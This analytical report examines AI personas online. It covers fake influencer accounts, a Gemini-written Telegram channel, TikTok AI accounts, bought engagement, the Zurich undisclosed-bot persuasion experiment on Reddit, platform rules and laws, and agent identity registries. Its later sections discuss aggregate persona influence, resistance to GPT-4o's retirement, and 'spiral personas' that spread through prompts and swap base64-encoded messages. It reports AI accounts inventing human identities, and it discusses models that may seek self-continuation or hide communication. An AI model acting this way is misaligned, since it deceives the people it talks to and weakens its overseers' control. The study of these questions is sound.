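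Instagram removed Foster's account on 19 March 2026, according to La Sicilia, shortly after the Post asked about it. Silverman and Mantzarlis had sent Meta a list of ten such accounts, including Foster's, with nearly 3 million followers between them. Nine were still online when Silverman and Mantzarlis published.

The operator lost a million followers at once with the removal, but anyone can generate a similar character. On 1 November 2026, an account on X posted an image of a soldier called "Anna Blackwell" travelling with Trump's entourage. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the image was AI-generated and that the character appeared to be based on Foster. Nobody has shown that the same operator created both characters. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* that content mills were by then making thousands of patriotic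 soldier videos, so many other operators could have created Blackwell.

### A Telegram channel that switched to AI

Foster's operator used AI from the start, but a Telegram channel called American Patriot ran for more than four years before its operator used any. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* traces the channel to a single Russian-speaking man who posed as an American conservative and seems to have wanted money more than political influence.

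He opened the channel on 6 February 2021, while Facebook and Twitter were banning many believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory, who were moving to Telegram. For two years he mostly forwarded other channels' posts about dubious cryptocurrencies. From January 2023 he shared links to news stories with a few conspiracy keywords attached. He began using AI-generated images in September 2025, and by early 2026 Google's Gemini model was writing the posts.

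Gemini wrote as an American veteran, rewriting news stories in QAnon's cryptic, military style. The software normally sent each draft to the man for approval, though he could turn this step off. His first version posted every 20 minutes all night and included Russian slang in the English text. He noticed and complained to Gemini, which changed the program to post only during American waking hours, making the posts look more human.

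The channel had about 17,000 subscribers when Trend Micro investigated it in May 2026. The company at one point attributes this figure to the man's use of Gemini, but its timeline suggests that he had gathered much of the audience by hand. AI clearly saved him work, but Trend Micro gives no earlier subscriber counts, so it isn't clear whether the channel grew or shrank after he switched to AI.

The channel gained an average of about 270 subscribers a month, while Foster's account gained roughly 250,000. This is partly because Instagram recommends posts to strangers far more than Telegram does.

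The man appears to have earned little from his subscribers. He asked Gemini how much he could make by driving up a token's price and selling once his chatbot had 5,000 active users. But the chatbot was broken when Trend Micro examined it, and something disrupted his token sale before it brought in much. He emptied at least one person's cryptocurrency wallet, though Trend Micro doesn't say whether the victim followed the channel.

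### AI Forensics' TikTok accounts

In a larger study for the research group AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined 383 TikTok accounts that used generative AI to produce posts with little human effort. The study gives a better idea of what operators post and how much of it spreads.

The researchers found the accounts by training TikTok to recommend AI videos to a new account. They watched a few dozen known AI videos, then scrolled through the "For You" feed, where TikTok chooses what to show. They watched apparent AI videos to the end and skipped everything else within five seconds. After three two-hour sessions in July and August 2025, they took the account names from their viewing history. They monitored 354 of the accounts daily from 13 August to 13 September.

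Those 354 accounts had published 43,798 posts and received more than 4.5 billion views, or about 100,000 views per post. A new account is unlikely to match that average, because the researchers could find only accounts that TikTok was already recommending. The feed also showed them more of whatever they had just watched, which led to a large share of sexualised women in the sample.

Many of the accounts posted cartoon food, animals or toddlers and had no character that anyone could mistake for a person. Others showed the same AI-generated woman in every post and wrote captions in the first person. AI Forensics infers automation from frequent, nearly identical posts, and one account published 70 in a day. But the 205 accounts that posted during the month averaged under two posts a day, which a person could manage by hand.

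Posting more often did not reliably bring more views. None of the ten busiest accounts was among the ten most viewed, and the correlation between posts and views was 0.20. The busiest account published 374 videos in the month, averaging 23,411 views each, or about 9 million in total, while the most viewed account got 98 million. A few hits mattered more than steady output, and operators could afford many failures, since a typical clip cost about $0.80 to $2.50 by AI Forensics' estimates.

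More than half of the AI-generated posts (55%) carried no label. Creators had labelled 42% themselves, and TikTok had added its own label to 1.4%. The researchers found no relevant link between labels and reach, but this is only weak evidence that hiding the AI doesn't help, because creators chose which posts to label. Only 5% of comments questioned whether a post was authentic, though viewers who didn't raise the question may have known the post was AI-generated and not minded.

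By 13 November 2025, 68 of the 383 accounts (18%) were no longer accessible. AI Forensics couldn't tell which TikTok had removed and which their owners had deleted. One of them, realscarytok, posted fake news reports. It had more than 85 million views by mid-September and disappeared in October. Its operator had two other accounts.

### Views, followers and trust

The 354 accounts averaged nearly 13 million views each, or 4.5 billion in total, but only 129 of them (36%) had more than 10,000 followers when monitoring began. TikTok shows videos to many people who don't follow the account, so a clip can reach millions but bring in few followers. The correlation between gaining views and gaining followers was 0.44, so view growth accounts for about a fifth of the variation in follower growth.

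People may follow an account without trusting it. AI Forensics describes two accounts that built a following with free entertainment videos and then began advertising health supplements. Views and other engagement fell steeply on both, so their followers were little help in selling the supplements. TikTok may have limited the advertisements' reach, or viewers may have found them dull.

*Post-truth and beyond* (Diaz, 2026) appeared under the line "A fake soldier duped a million patriots for OnlyFans cash". Foster's follower count doesn't support that claim. Some commenters pointed out that she was AI, and one of her keenest admirers was a Brazilian transport official. Other followers may have been there for the joke, and some may not have been people.

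### Bought engagement

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested how easily an operator can buy an audience. Between September and November 2025, they published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten providers. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered some 100,000 of these interactions. The report gives the cost as €252, or about a quarter of a cent per interaction. This figure is approximate because the report gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements.

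| Platform | Price of one fake account | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 cents | 22% | 84% |
| X | 1.3 cents | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 cents | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 cents | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | 8.6 cents | 39% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 cents | 55% | 100% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 cents | 96% | 70% |

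On Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte, likes and other interactions often outlasted the accounts that produced them. The report gives contradictory figures for how much engagement remained on TikTok. Reporting fake accounts to the platforms had little effect. None removed more than a quarter of those the researchers reported.

Suppose a persona has 10,000 followers, and its operator bought 4,000 of them. At the removal rates in the table, after five weeks it would have 9,120 followers on Instagram, 34% of them fake, or 6,720 on X, 11% of them fake. The same follower count is therefore better evidence of a real audience on X than on Instagram, especially if the account has had it for a while.

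The experiment involved small purchases, and a million fake followers arriving in four months would be much easier to spot. The experiment doesn't show that Foster's operator bought followers, and nobody has published an audit of her followers. Comment counts are also unreliable. In the test with advertisements, Instagram posts received more than three times as many fake comments as the researchers had ordered. Paid subscriptions would be better evidence of a real audience, but Fanvue declined to share information about Foster's page.

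### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether undisclosed AI accounts could change people's minds. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who reconsider their view award the commenter a "delta".

The team ran 34 accounts from November 2024 to March 2025. According to its summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model picked one through a knockout tournament, and software published it after a delay. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. For some posts, the models also received a guess at the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's last 100 posts and comments. For others, the team used a model trained on comments that had already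 earned deltas.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The accounts also gained more than 10,000 karma, about 300 each. In the team's summary, deltas went to 18% of the personalised comments, 17% of those based on the post alone and 9% of those from the specially trained model. Ordinary users' comments earned one about 3% of the time. The Decoder's totals give a lower overall rate for the AI, 7.7%, which is still well above the human rate. The summary covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts the team had answered, because the rest were later deleted. The personalised and generic results are too close to show that profiling people helped.

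Many of the comments relied on invented identities and experiences. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group, and 65% appealed to personal experience. According to the moderators, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

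The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university that the team had manipulated people without their consent and broken the forum's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had harmed the forum itself, since members can no longer be sure they are talking to people. Reddit banned the accounts, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

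The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The university judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, another Zurich team (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) used a bot that openly identified itself as AI. But neither alternative would have shown how well hidden AI accounts persuade people in a live debate.

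The Zurich experiment does not settle that question either. Its human baseline came from ordinary users, who chose which posts to answer and usually had no reason to write 16 drafts. A fairer test would have randomly assigned some posts to skilled people with similar preparation. A delta also shows what someone was willing to concede in public at the time, and they may not hold that view later.

The team reports that no forum member said they suspected its comments were AI-generated. But Reddit's spam filters may have caught most of the accounts. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost and so a weak source, reports that the filters had "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34, hiding their posts without telling them.

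All the accounts concealed that they were AI, so the results can't show whether accounts that disclosed it would have persuaded fewer people, as some research on disclosure and trust would suggest. The team also didn't assign the false identities at random, so nobody can tell whether an argument won more deltas when the account claimed to be a trauma counsellor than it would have without that claim. It is also unknown whether accounts became more persuasive as their karma grew. To test that, the team would have had to compare how equally good arguments did when posted from new and established accounts.

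## How platforms, laws and identity registries limit or secure AI personas

When Instagram removed Jessica Foster's account, the persona's operator lost a million followers. Courts and regulators rarely act as fast as platforms can, so a platform's rules usually matter more to a persona from day to day than the law does.

### What a suspension takes away

A platform can also punish an account without removing its audience. Twitch used to suspend whole channels, but according to WIN.gg, it later split suspensions into two kinds, one for streaming and one for chat. A streaming suspension ends the broadcast, prevents new ones and disables chat on the streamer's own channel. The streamer can still log in and chat elsewhere, and viewers can still watch old videos. If Vedal, who created Neuro-sama, were suspended from streaming for two weeks, he would lose income, but newcomers could still discover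 the persona through its past broadcasts.

X can cut off a creator's revenue without taking away their followers. Miller (2026), in *X Enhances Content Policies with 90-Day Revenue Bans on AI Combat Footage*, reports that creators who post AI-made war footage without disclosing it lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days. The ban therefore does little to deter a persona that earns its money on another site, as Foster did.

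Platforms sometimes compete with the operators they police. In August 2025 Eliza Labs, which makes software for AI agents, sued X for suspending its account and that of its founder, Shaw Walters. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* reports its claim that X obtained technical information from Eliza Labs, removed the company from the platform and launched copycat products. According to MLex's *Software developer hits X Corp. with US antitrust claims over de-platforming* (2025), Eliza Labs also alleges that X used the suspensions to press it into buying a very expensive developer's licence. These are one side's allegations, but X does have a conflict of interest, because it decides which AI accounts may stay on the platform and also runs one itself, @grok.

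### What the platforms allow

| Platform | Automated accounts | AI-made content |
|---|---|---|
| X | Allowed within limits; AI reply bots need written approval | Loss of revenue share for undisclosed war footage |
| Reddit | Allowed with an [App] label | No sitewide rule on AI-written text |
| TikTok | Bans automation used to run many accounts or post repetitively | Label required for realistic people and scenes |
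| Twitch | The channel's owner answers for what an AI character says | Ordinary conduct rules |
| Meta | Personal Facebook profiles must belong to real people | Label required for realistic video and audio, but not for still images |

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, restrict several ways of gaining an audience. An automated account may post for entertainment, but it may not like posts, follow people in bulk or reply to strangers because their posts contain a keyword. It may reply to someone who has mentioned it, once per interaction. Following an account doesn't count as asking for a reply. @grok's replies to people who tag it fit these rules. It is less clear whether Truth Terminal's replies do, because the rules don't specify whether a reply is automated when a model drafts it and a person posts it.

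X is less clear about whether bots must carry labels. Its help page, *About automated account labels*, says the automation rules require bots to display a label and stay connected to a human-run account, and its developer checklist includes labelling. But the April 2026 rules contain no such requirement, and the help page still describes the label as a test for invited accounts. If X enforced labelling, readers could see which account manages a bot, though that account could be anonymous.

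In March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a policy under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that [App] labels for bots began appearing on profiles on 31 March. Reddit also removes about 100,000 accounts a day and may ask for proof that a person is behind a suspicious account. Openly artificial agents like o1, which Reddit suspended during the AI Village's first fundraiser, now have a way to register, though individual communities can still refuse them.

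Huffman chose not to restrict AI-written text across Reddit, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). A person can therefore paste a model's comments into an ordinary account and pass the human check. The Zurich accounts posted through software, so Reddit could treat them as undeclared bots. If the researchers had pasted in the same comments by hand, the bot label would not have applied, even though the invented trauma counsellor would have been just as misleading.

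The guidelines in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) require a label on AI content that shows realistic people or scenes, and exempt artistic styles such as anime, so a photorealistic influencer would need a label but an avatar like Neuro-sama's would not. TikTok also bans pretending to be a fake person "with the goal of misleading people", which would cover a character like Foster even if each video carried a label. ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, a record of platforms' terms, shows that the labelling rule was still in place in late September 2026.

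How well such a rule works depends on how well it is enforced. TikTok reports blocking more than 2 billion spam accounts before anyone could use them, apparently in 2024. Yet more than half of the AI-made posts in AI Forensics' 2025 sample had no label.

### Meta as operator and buyer

Meta has also run its own AI personas, including some with profile pictures and life stories that it deleted in January 2025. Fortune describes one called "Liz", which told the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah that it was a Black queer mother but had told a white friend of hers that it was Italian American. Another, "Grandpa Brian", posed as a retired entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938. When a CNN journalist questioned it, the chatbot said its biography was fictional.

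A Meta spokeswoman said that a bug had stopped people from blocking the characters, and that the company was removing them to fix it. Deleting every character was a drastic way to fix a blocking bug, and it happened during a public backlash, which probably also influenced the decision. The Brian character's replies to CNN included a claim that Meta wanted to profit from emotional manipulation, but this isn't evidence of Meta's motives, because language models readily produce confessions in answer to leading questions. Meta owned both the characters and the platform, so nobody else could keep the accounts going.

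When Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, it gained control of the names, followers and karma of other people's agents, though the owners kept their own models and personality files. Moltbook also wrote the checklist that many agents fetched and followed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents changed their behaviour at once when the site imposed a hard limit, such as a cap on posting, but mostly ignored advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. Like the buyer of a human social network, Meta could change what users saw, but it could also change the instructions that many of them followed.

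### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment agreed in May 2026 gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems, and those who use them professionally | Chatbots that talk to people, marks on generated output, deepfakes, some text on public matters | Private use, and text for which a human reviewer takes editorial responsibility |
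| California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019 | Anyone using a bot to deal with Californians on a large platform | Posing as a human to deceive someone into a purchase or to influence a vote | Deception for other purposes, and accounts that people mostly run |
| New York's synthetic performer law, in force since June 2026 | Whoever makes an advertisement and knows it contains such a performer | AI-made performers who look human but aren't recognisable as a real one | Audio advertisements, some promotion of films and games, and media that merely carry the advertisement |
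| China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users who publish | Visible labels and hidden metadata on generated text, images, sound and video | Whether the character behind the content is honest about itself |

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A professional user must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as convincing fakes that resemble existing people, objects, places or events. Foster's pictures with Trump clearly fit this definition. A picture of an invented woman in an invented kitchen may not, though the company that made the image generator would still have to mark the file as AI-generated. A discreet disclosure is enough for satire and fiction.

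A persona can fall outside some of these laws if a human approves its posts. California defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Andy Ayrey could argue that Truth Terminal isn't a bot, since he approves every post. The operator of the American Patriot channel could try the same argument, even though Gemini wrote the posts and he only pressed a button. The EU's exemption for reviewed text is narrower, because someone must also hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. A separate California law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would take it for human.

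New York's law is aimed at characters like Aitana López, but only in advertisements. The ordinary posts that build her following need no disclosure under this law. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is small compared with López's reported earnings.

China places more of the burden on platforms. They must check uploaded files for hidden metadata and label the content as AI-generated if they find it. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the content AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If there are only technical traces of generation, the platform labels it as suspected. A persona's operator can still get files without a visible label by asking the AI service for them and accepting responsibility for labelling them, but the service must then keep records of the request for at least six months.

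These laws regulate what the audience knows about a persona, but none of them limits how many followers an honestly labelled persona may gather. Neuro-sama's audience, for example, has grown even though viewers know the persona is an AI.

### Who owns the money and the name

An AI persona can't legally own property today, so its money belongs to a person or an organisation. It can still control money if it holds a crypto wallet's private key, because whoever has the key can move the coins. Lobstar gave away its tokens this way, though it never legally owned them.

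An operator can register a persona's name as a trademark, but the account exists under the platform's terms. When a bankruptcy trustee tried to sell the media company Infowars in 2024, X objected to including Infowars's X accounts in the sale and argued that X owned the service behind them. TikTok forbids users to give anyone else their login details, so an operator can't hand over an account in the ordinary way. Copyright protection for the persona's writings is also weak. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author. Ayrey might claim rights in his selection of Truth Terminal's posts, but probably not in a joke that the model wrote alone.

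Several US states have passed laws to prevent AI from being recognised as a legal person. Idaho barred AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah forbade its government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood in 2024. These laws change little immediately, since no state treated an AI as a person before, but they stop courts and agencies in those states from recognising AI personhood later without new legislation.

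These laws don't stop a company or non-profit from holding a persona's assets, as Ayrey plans for the Truth Collective. In states that have them, they would stop the last step of his plan, in which the bot owns itself. Ayrey, who lives in New Zealand, could set up the Truth Collective outside those states, but it might then have trouble enforcing the bot's ownership within them.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a way for a program to control property without owning it. A person sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that binds it to follow the program's decisions, and then withdraws. The company owns the property, and the program in effect runs the company. It is doubtful that this would work well, because the uniform act on which many states base their laws dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in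 2025, would largely block this approach in the state by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, officers or managers.

The best argument for such laws is that somebody should be answerable for harm. If MJ Rathbun had owned itself, Scott Shambaugh would have had no operator to pursue, even in principle. A defender of limited personhood could answer that a self-owning agent might pay damages, whereas an anonymous operator pays nothing. That holds only if the agent has enough money and cannot move it beyond a court's reach.

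### How an agent registry works

ERC-8004 is a standard for giving agents a public identity on the Ethereum blockchain. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025 (Singh, 2026, *ERC-8004*). It is meant to help people and agents deal with agents they have no prior reason to trust.

The operator first enters the agent in the Identity Registry, which creates a uniquely numbered token owned by the operator's blockchain address. The token points to a file that describes the agent, what it can do and where to reach it. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the tokens follow an existing format for digital collectibles, which makes the agents easy to browse and transfer. The registry shows which address controls the agent but doesn't identify who is behind that address. *Tempting the Agent* calls this a protocol identity, as opposed to an economic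 identity, which would lead to someone who can be held accountable.

A client who has used the agent can then leave a rating in the Reputation Registry. The standard does not require a single way to combine ratings, so two marketplaces can give the same agent different scores. The method matters because operators can create fake clients at little cost. If ten real clients rate an agent at 40 out of 100 on average, and its operator adds 90 ratings of 100 from their own addresses, the plain average is 94. A marketplace that counts only clients it recognises would show 40. It could instead count only ratings with proof of payment, but an operator can pay their own agent and lose little more than the transaction fees.

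The Validation Registry is for claims that somebody can check, so it suits calculations better than jokes. An agent requests a check of a piece of work, and a validator records the result. The validator may rerun the job with money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output. Other checks can use secure hardware to confirm which software ran, or a trusted judge to assess the work.

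Such a proof could have confirmed that Ayrey's model wrote a given Truth Terminal post. To show how many drafts he had rejected, Ayrey would also have had to record them all, and outsiders would have needed to know that he hadn't run the model elsewhere.

RNWY's *ERC-8004* reports more than 24,000 registrations in the first week after the standard launched on Ethereum's main network. RNWY sells identity services for agents, so it has an interest in the standard's success. The number of registrations is also a poor measure of the number of working agents, as it was on Moltbook.

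### Traceable misconduct and portable standing

A lasting, verified identity would address the worst feature of the MJ Rathbun case, which was that nobody could connect the attack to a person. It would also make it harder to cheat and return under a new name, the weakness *Tempting the Agent* focuses on. But the same identity preserves what the persona has gained. If ratings survive a ban, a change of platform or a sale, an operator can use a reputation built over years in one place to gain trust elsewhere.

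Verification is most justified where a persona handles money or asks for access to someone's systems, because a victim then needs a real person to hold responsible. For a joke account, the benefit is smaller and the loss of privacy may be greater. Verification methods also prove different things. According to PPC Land, a passkey, which needs a physical action such as a touch, suggests that a person is present, but one person could use it for many accounts. A service such as World ID tries to confirm that each user is a different individual without learning their name. That could help a platform keep a banned operator out, but it wouldn't identify the operator for Shambaugh to sue. A government ID would identify the operator if someone kept the record and had a lawful reason to disclose it.

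There is also a reasonable case for portable reputation. If X suspends an honest agent without good cause, the operator can still show the agent's ratings from a public registry elsewhere, which weakens X's power over the operator. The agent would still lose its followers, because ERC-8004 carries only ratings.

There are good reasons to limit how much reputation carries over between platforms. A hundred small code fixes are weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with a customer's savings, even if every rating is honest. Personas that joined one platform early would also start ahead on the next, which would spread cumulative advantage across sites. Mistakes would carry over too. Reddit users already worry that hostile people will report them as bots, and a false accusation would do more damage if every other platform imported it.

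Identity sales are probably the easiest problem to reduce. A marketplace could ignore ratings from before a token's last transfer, so a buyer would have to earn new ones. RNWY offers an identity that can't be transferred. Neither measure stops an operator from privately selling the wallet's key, though a careful buyer would worry that the seller had kept a copy.

Platforms could also share records of serious misconduct but not good ratings, so that misconduct on one platform would count against a persona on others without letting it carry its influence to them. On its own, however, this would let operators escape a bad record by starting a new persona. It would work only if platforms could tell that both personas had the same operator, so even a system designed to limit accumulated standing would need some form of verification.

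## Whether the influence of many AI personas adds up

Platforms and regulators deal with AI personas one account at a time. But thousands of personas that each have little influence might have a great deal between them. The argument for worrying about this goes as follows:

1. Many personas run on a few models.
2. Those models lean slightly towards gaining attention or keeping their place, whatever character they play.
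3. The personas' audiences persist.
4. The leanings all point the same way.
5. The total influence therefore grows, even though no single persona seeks much.

The influence of many personas can add up when they share even a slight leaning. Suppose 10,000 personas each push public opinion on some question by one unit. If each picks its direction by a coin toss, the pushes mostly cancel and leave a net push of roughly 100 units (√10,000). If a shared leaning makes 55% of them push the same way, the net push is about 1,000 units (5,500 − 4,500). Someone studying a single persona would probably not notice such a small leaning.

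The premises are weaker. A few companies make most of the strong models, and in Roytburg and Ippolito's simulations the model affected the response to a post more than the persona did. But two of the best-known personas, Truth Terminal and @grok, use models from different companies. Audiences persist if measured by follower counts, but the accounts that dominated discussion on Moltbook changed from day to day.

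The leaning is mostly an assumption. PropensityLabs found influence-seeking posts on Moltbook, but people may have written many of them. It is also unclear what leaning "the same way" would mean. Two personas that both want more followers compete, so their leanings work against each other. Leanings add up only if they favour a common result, such as people relying more on AI or accepting a particular belief.

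### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. This would happen because AI became more competitive than people in one role after another, including companionship. Their argument doesn't depend on the assumption about leanings.

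In their argument about culture, ideas and practices compete to spread. Until now, ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruined its communities tended to disappear with them. This put a rough limit on the harm it could do. If AI systems can also create, choose and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could survive without a healthy human community and spread before people had learned to resist it. Meanwhile, people would come to depend on AI for affection, patience and advice that they can't easily get from each other, and they would lose more by opting out as more of social life passed through AI.

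Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Sydney therefore persisted beyond its original chatbot without an account or followers of its own. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small.

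The paper describes a possible future but doesn't measure how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this and similar scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up so far, but better AI doesn't by itself show that people are losing influence. Public personas still depend on people to run their accounts and pay their bills, and most need a human audience to earn anything. This dependence is weakest in places like Moltbook, where agents both write and read the posts.

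### Why overlap matters

The combined reach of many personas depends on how much their audiences overlap. Suppose each of 100 personas reaches 1% of a population. If the audiences are independent, the chance that a given person sees none of the personas is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so together they reach about 63% of the population. If all 100 personas reach the same people, their combined reach is still 1%.

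| How the audiences overlap | People who see at least one persona | Average number of personas each of them sees |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 1 |
| By chance | 63% | 1.6 |
| All within the same tenth of the population | 10% | 10 |
| Completely | 1% | 100 |

Nobody seems to have measured how much the audiences of AI personas overlap. The overlap is probably well above chance, because people who follow one memecoin bot or AI streamer are more likely than other people to follow a second. If so, adding up follower counts would greatly overstate how many people the personas reach.

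Reach also doesn't measure trust or the power to change behaviour. Someone who laughs at a Truth Terminal joke adds as much to reach as someone who believes a false fact-check from @grok.

Overlap between audiences reduces the number of people persuaded less than it reduces the number reached. Suppose each persona has a 5% chance of changing the behaviour of each person who sees it. The 100 personas then change the behaviour of about 4.9% of the population if their audiences overlap only by chance, and about 1% if they all share the same audience. This gap is fivefold, compared with 63-fold for reach, because each person in the shared audience gets 100 chances to be persuaded. If each persona's chance is only 0.1%, the results are almost equal, at 0.100% with chance overlap and 0.095% with complete overlap.

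This calculation assumes that someone who has ignored 99 personas is as easy to persuade as anyone else, which is doubtful. But people may give extra weight to a claim they hear from 100 apparently separate sources, especially if they don't know that the same model wrote for all of them.

### The protests over GPT-4o

An AI's influence would be harder to reverse if its audience could keep it in service. The best evidence on this comes from GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

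On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many users complained, some about broken work routines and some about losing a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes apologies and a "strategic retreat". Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to adapt and preferred the model's warmth.

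In September 2025, users who had chosen GPT-4o found that ChatGPT was switching sensitive conversations to other models. They protested again, but OpenAI called the switching a safety measure and continued it. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and this time it did not reverse its decision.

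The #keep4o movement disputed OpenAI's 0.1% figure in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), complaining that it was based on about 800 million people, most of whom had free accounts and couldn't choose GPT-4o. The two sides may not disagree much about the numbers. If OpenAI did use that total, 0.1% would be 800,000 people, which is a large audience by most standards but a tiny part of ChatGPT's, and the campaign itself speaks of hundreds of thousands of paying subscribers.

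The protests continued on a smaller scale. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, counts 23,930 signatures on the main petition by October 2026. It also describes a February vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters, where about thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes. Campaigners first wanted OpenAI to bring the model back, then to release its weights, and later just to promise not to delete them. A petition for the weights got only 472 signatures. Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o after February, but a thread on OpenAI's developer forum gives 14 January 2027 as its shutdown date.

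The audience therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. Users' feedback may have had a longer effect on other models, since OpenAI says it shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Making those models warmer also gave users less reason to defend GPT-4o.

### Did the model win its own defenders?

Some people saw the campaign as a safety problem. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that it led them to resist its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) similarly suggests interpreting the protests as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capabilities.

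Attachment was clearly one reason people wanted to keep GPT-4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Wu studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an adequate replacement.

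Many users therefore had reasons that didn't depend on affection. Lai found that posts complaining about a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights. The campaign's press release cites this as proof that the revolt was "mathematically predictable", but Lai reports only an association and warns against treating it as a cause. Both studies cover small, vocal groups. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged nearly ten posts each.

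None of this shows that GPT-4o tried to save itself. The press release alleges that OpenAI had instructed the model to present the move to its successor as positive. If so, people were defending GPT-4o while it was encouraging them to switch. An AI can evidently gain defenders without an instrumental tendency to seek them.

The protests are an imperfect guide to what would happen to a public AI persona. GPT-4o's users talked to it privately, and some gave it a name and a character that nobody else met. Neuro-sama's fans share one character and already have a community, so they could probably organise faster. But most have never had a long private conversation with it, so each might lose less if it disappeared. Vedal also has more reason to listen than OpenAI did, because he would lose his main act, while OpenAI could expect most subscribers to switch to another model.

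A public following may also protect a persona's name without protecting the model behind it. xAI, for example, changed the model behind @grok but kept the name. If a model wanted to survive, a popular public persona might help it less than thousands of private users who could tell if it had been replaced.

### Lopez's observations of "spiral personas"

Some users spread material for their chatbot's persona. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found that from about April 2025, users began to report that their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had "awakened". Many then posted manifestos that the chatbot had written, full of mystical talk about spirals and consciousness. Lopez calls the personas behind these manifestos "spiral personas".

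Users also shared two kinds of text that could help a persona spread or survive. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few with GPT-5, and about half worked. "Spores" are files that describe a particular persona in enough detail to recreate it in a new conversation or a different model. Some users set up forums where the personas exchanged messages, which people copied back and forth. In one exchange the personas used base64, an encoding people can't read at a glance.

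Lopez compares the personas to parasites because she thinks most of them instill false beliefs in the people who help them spread. She leaves open whether the personas pursue goals or are a self-spreading pattern that emerged by accident, but considers the accident more likely.

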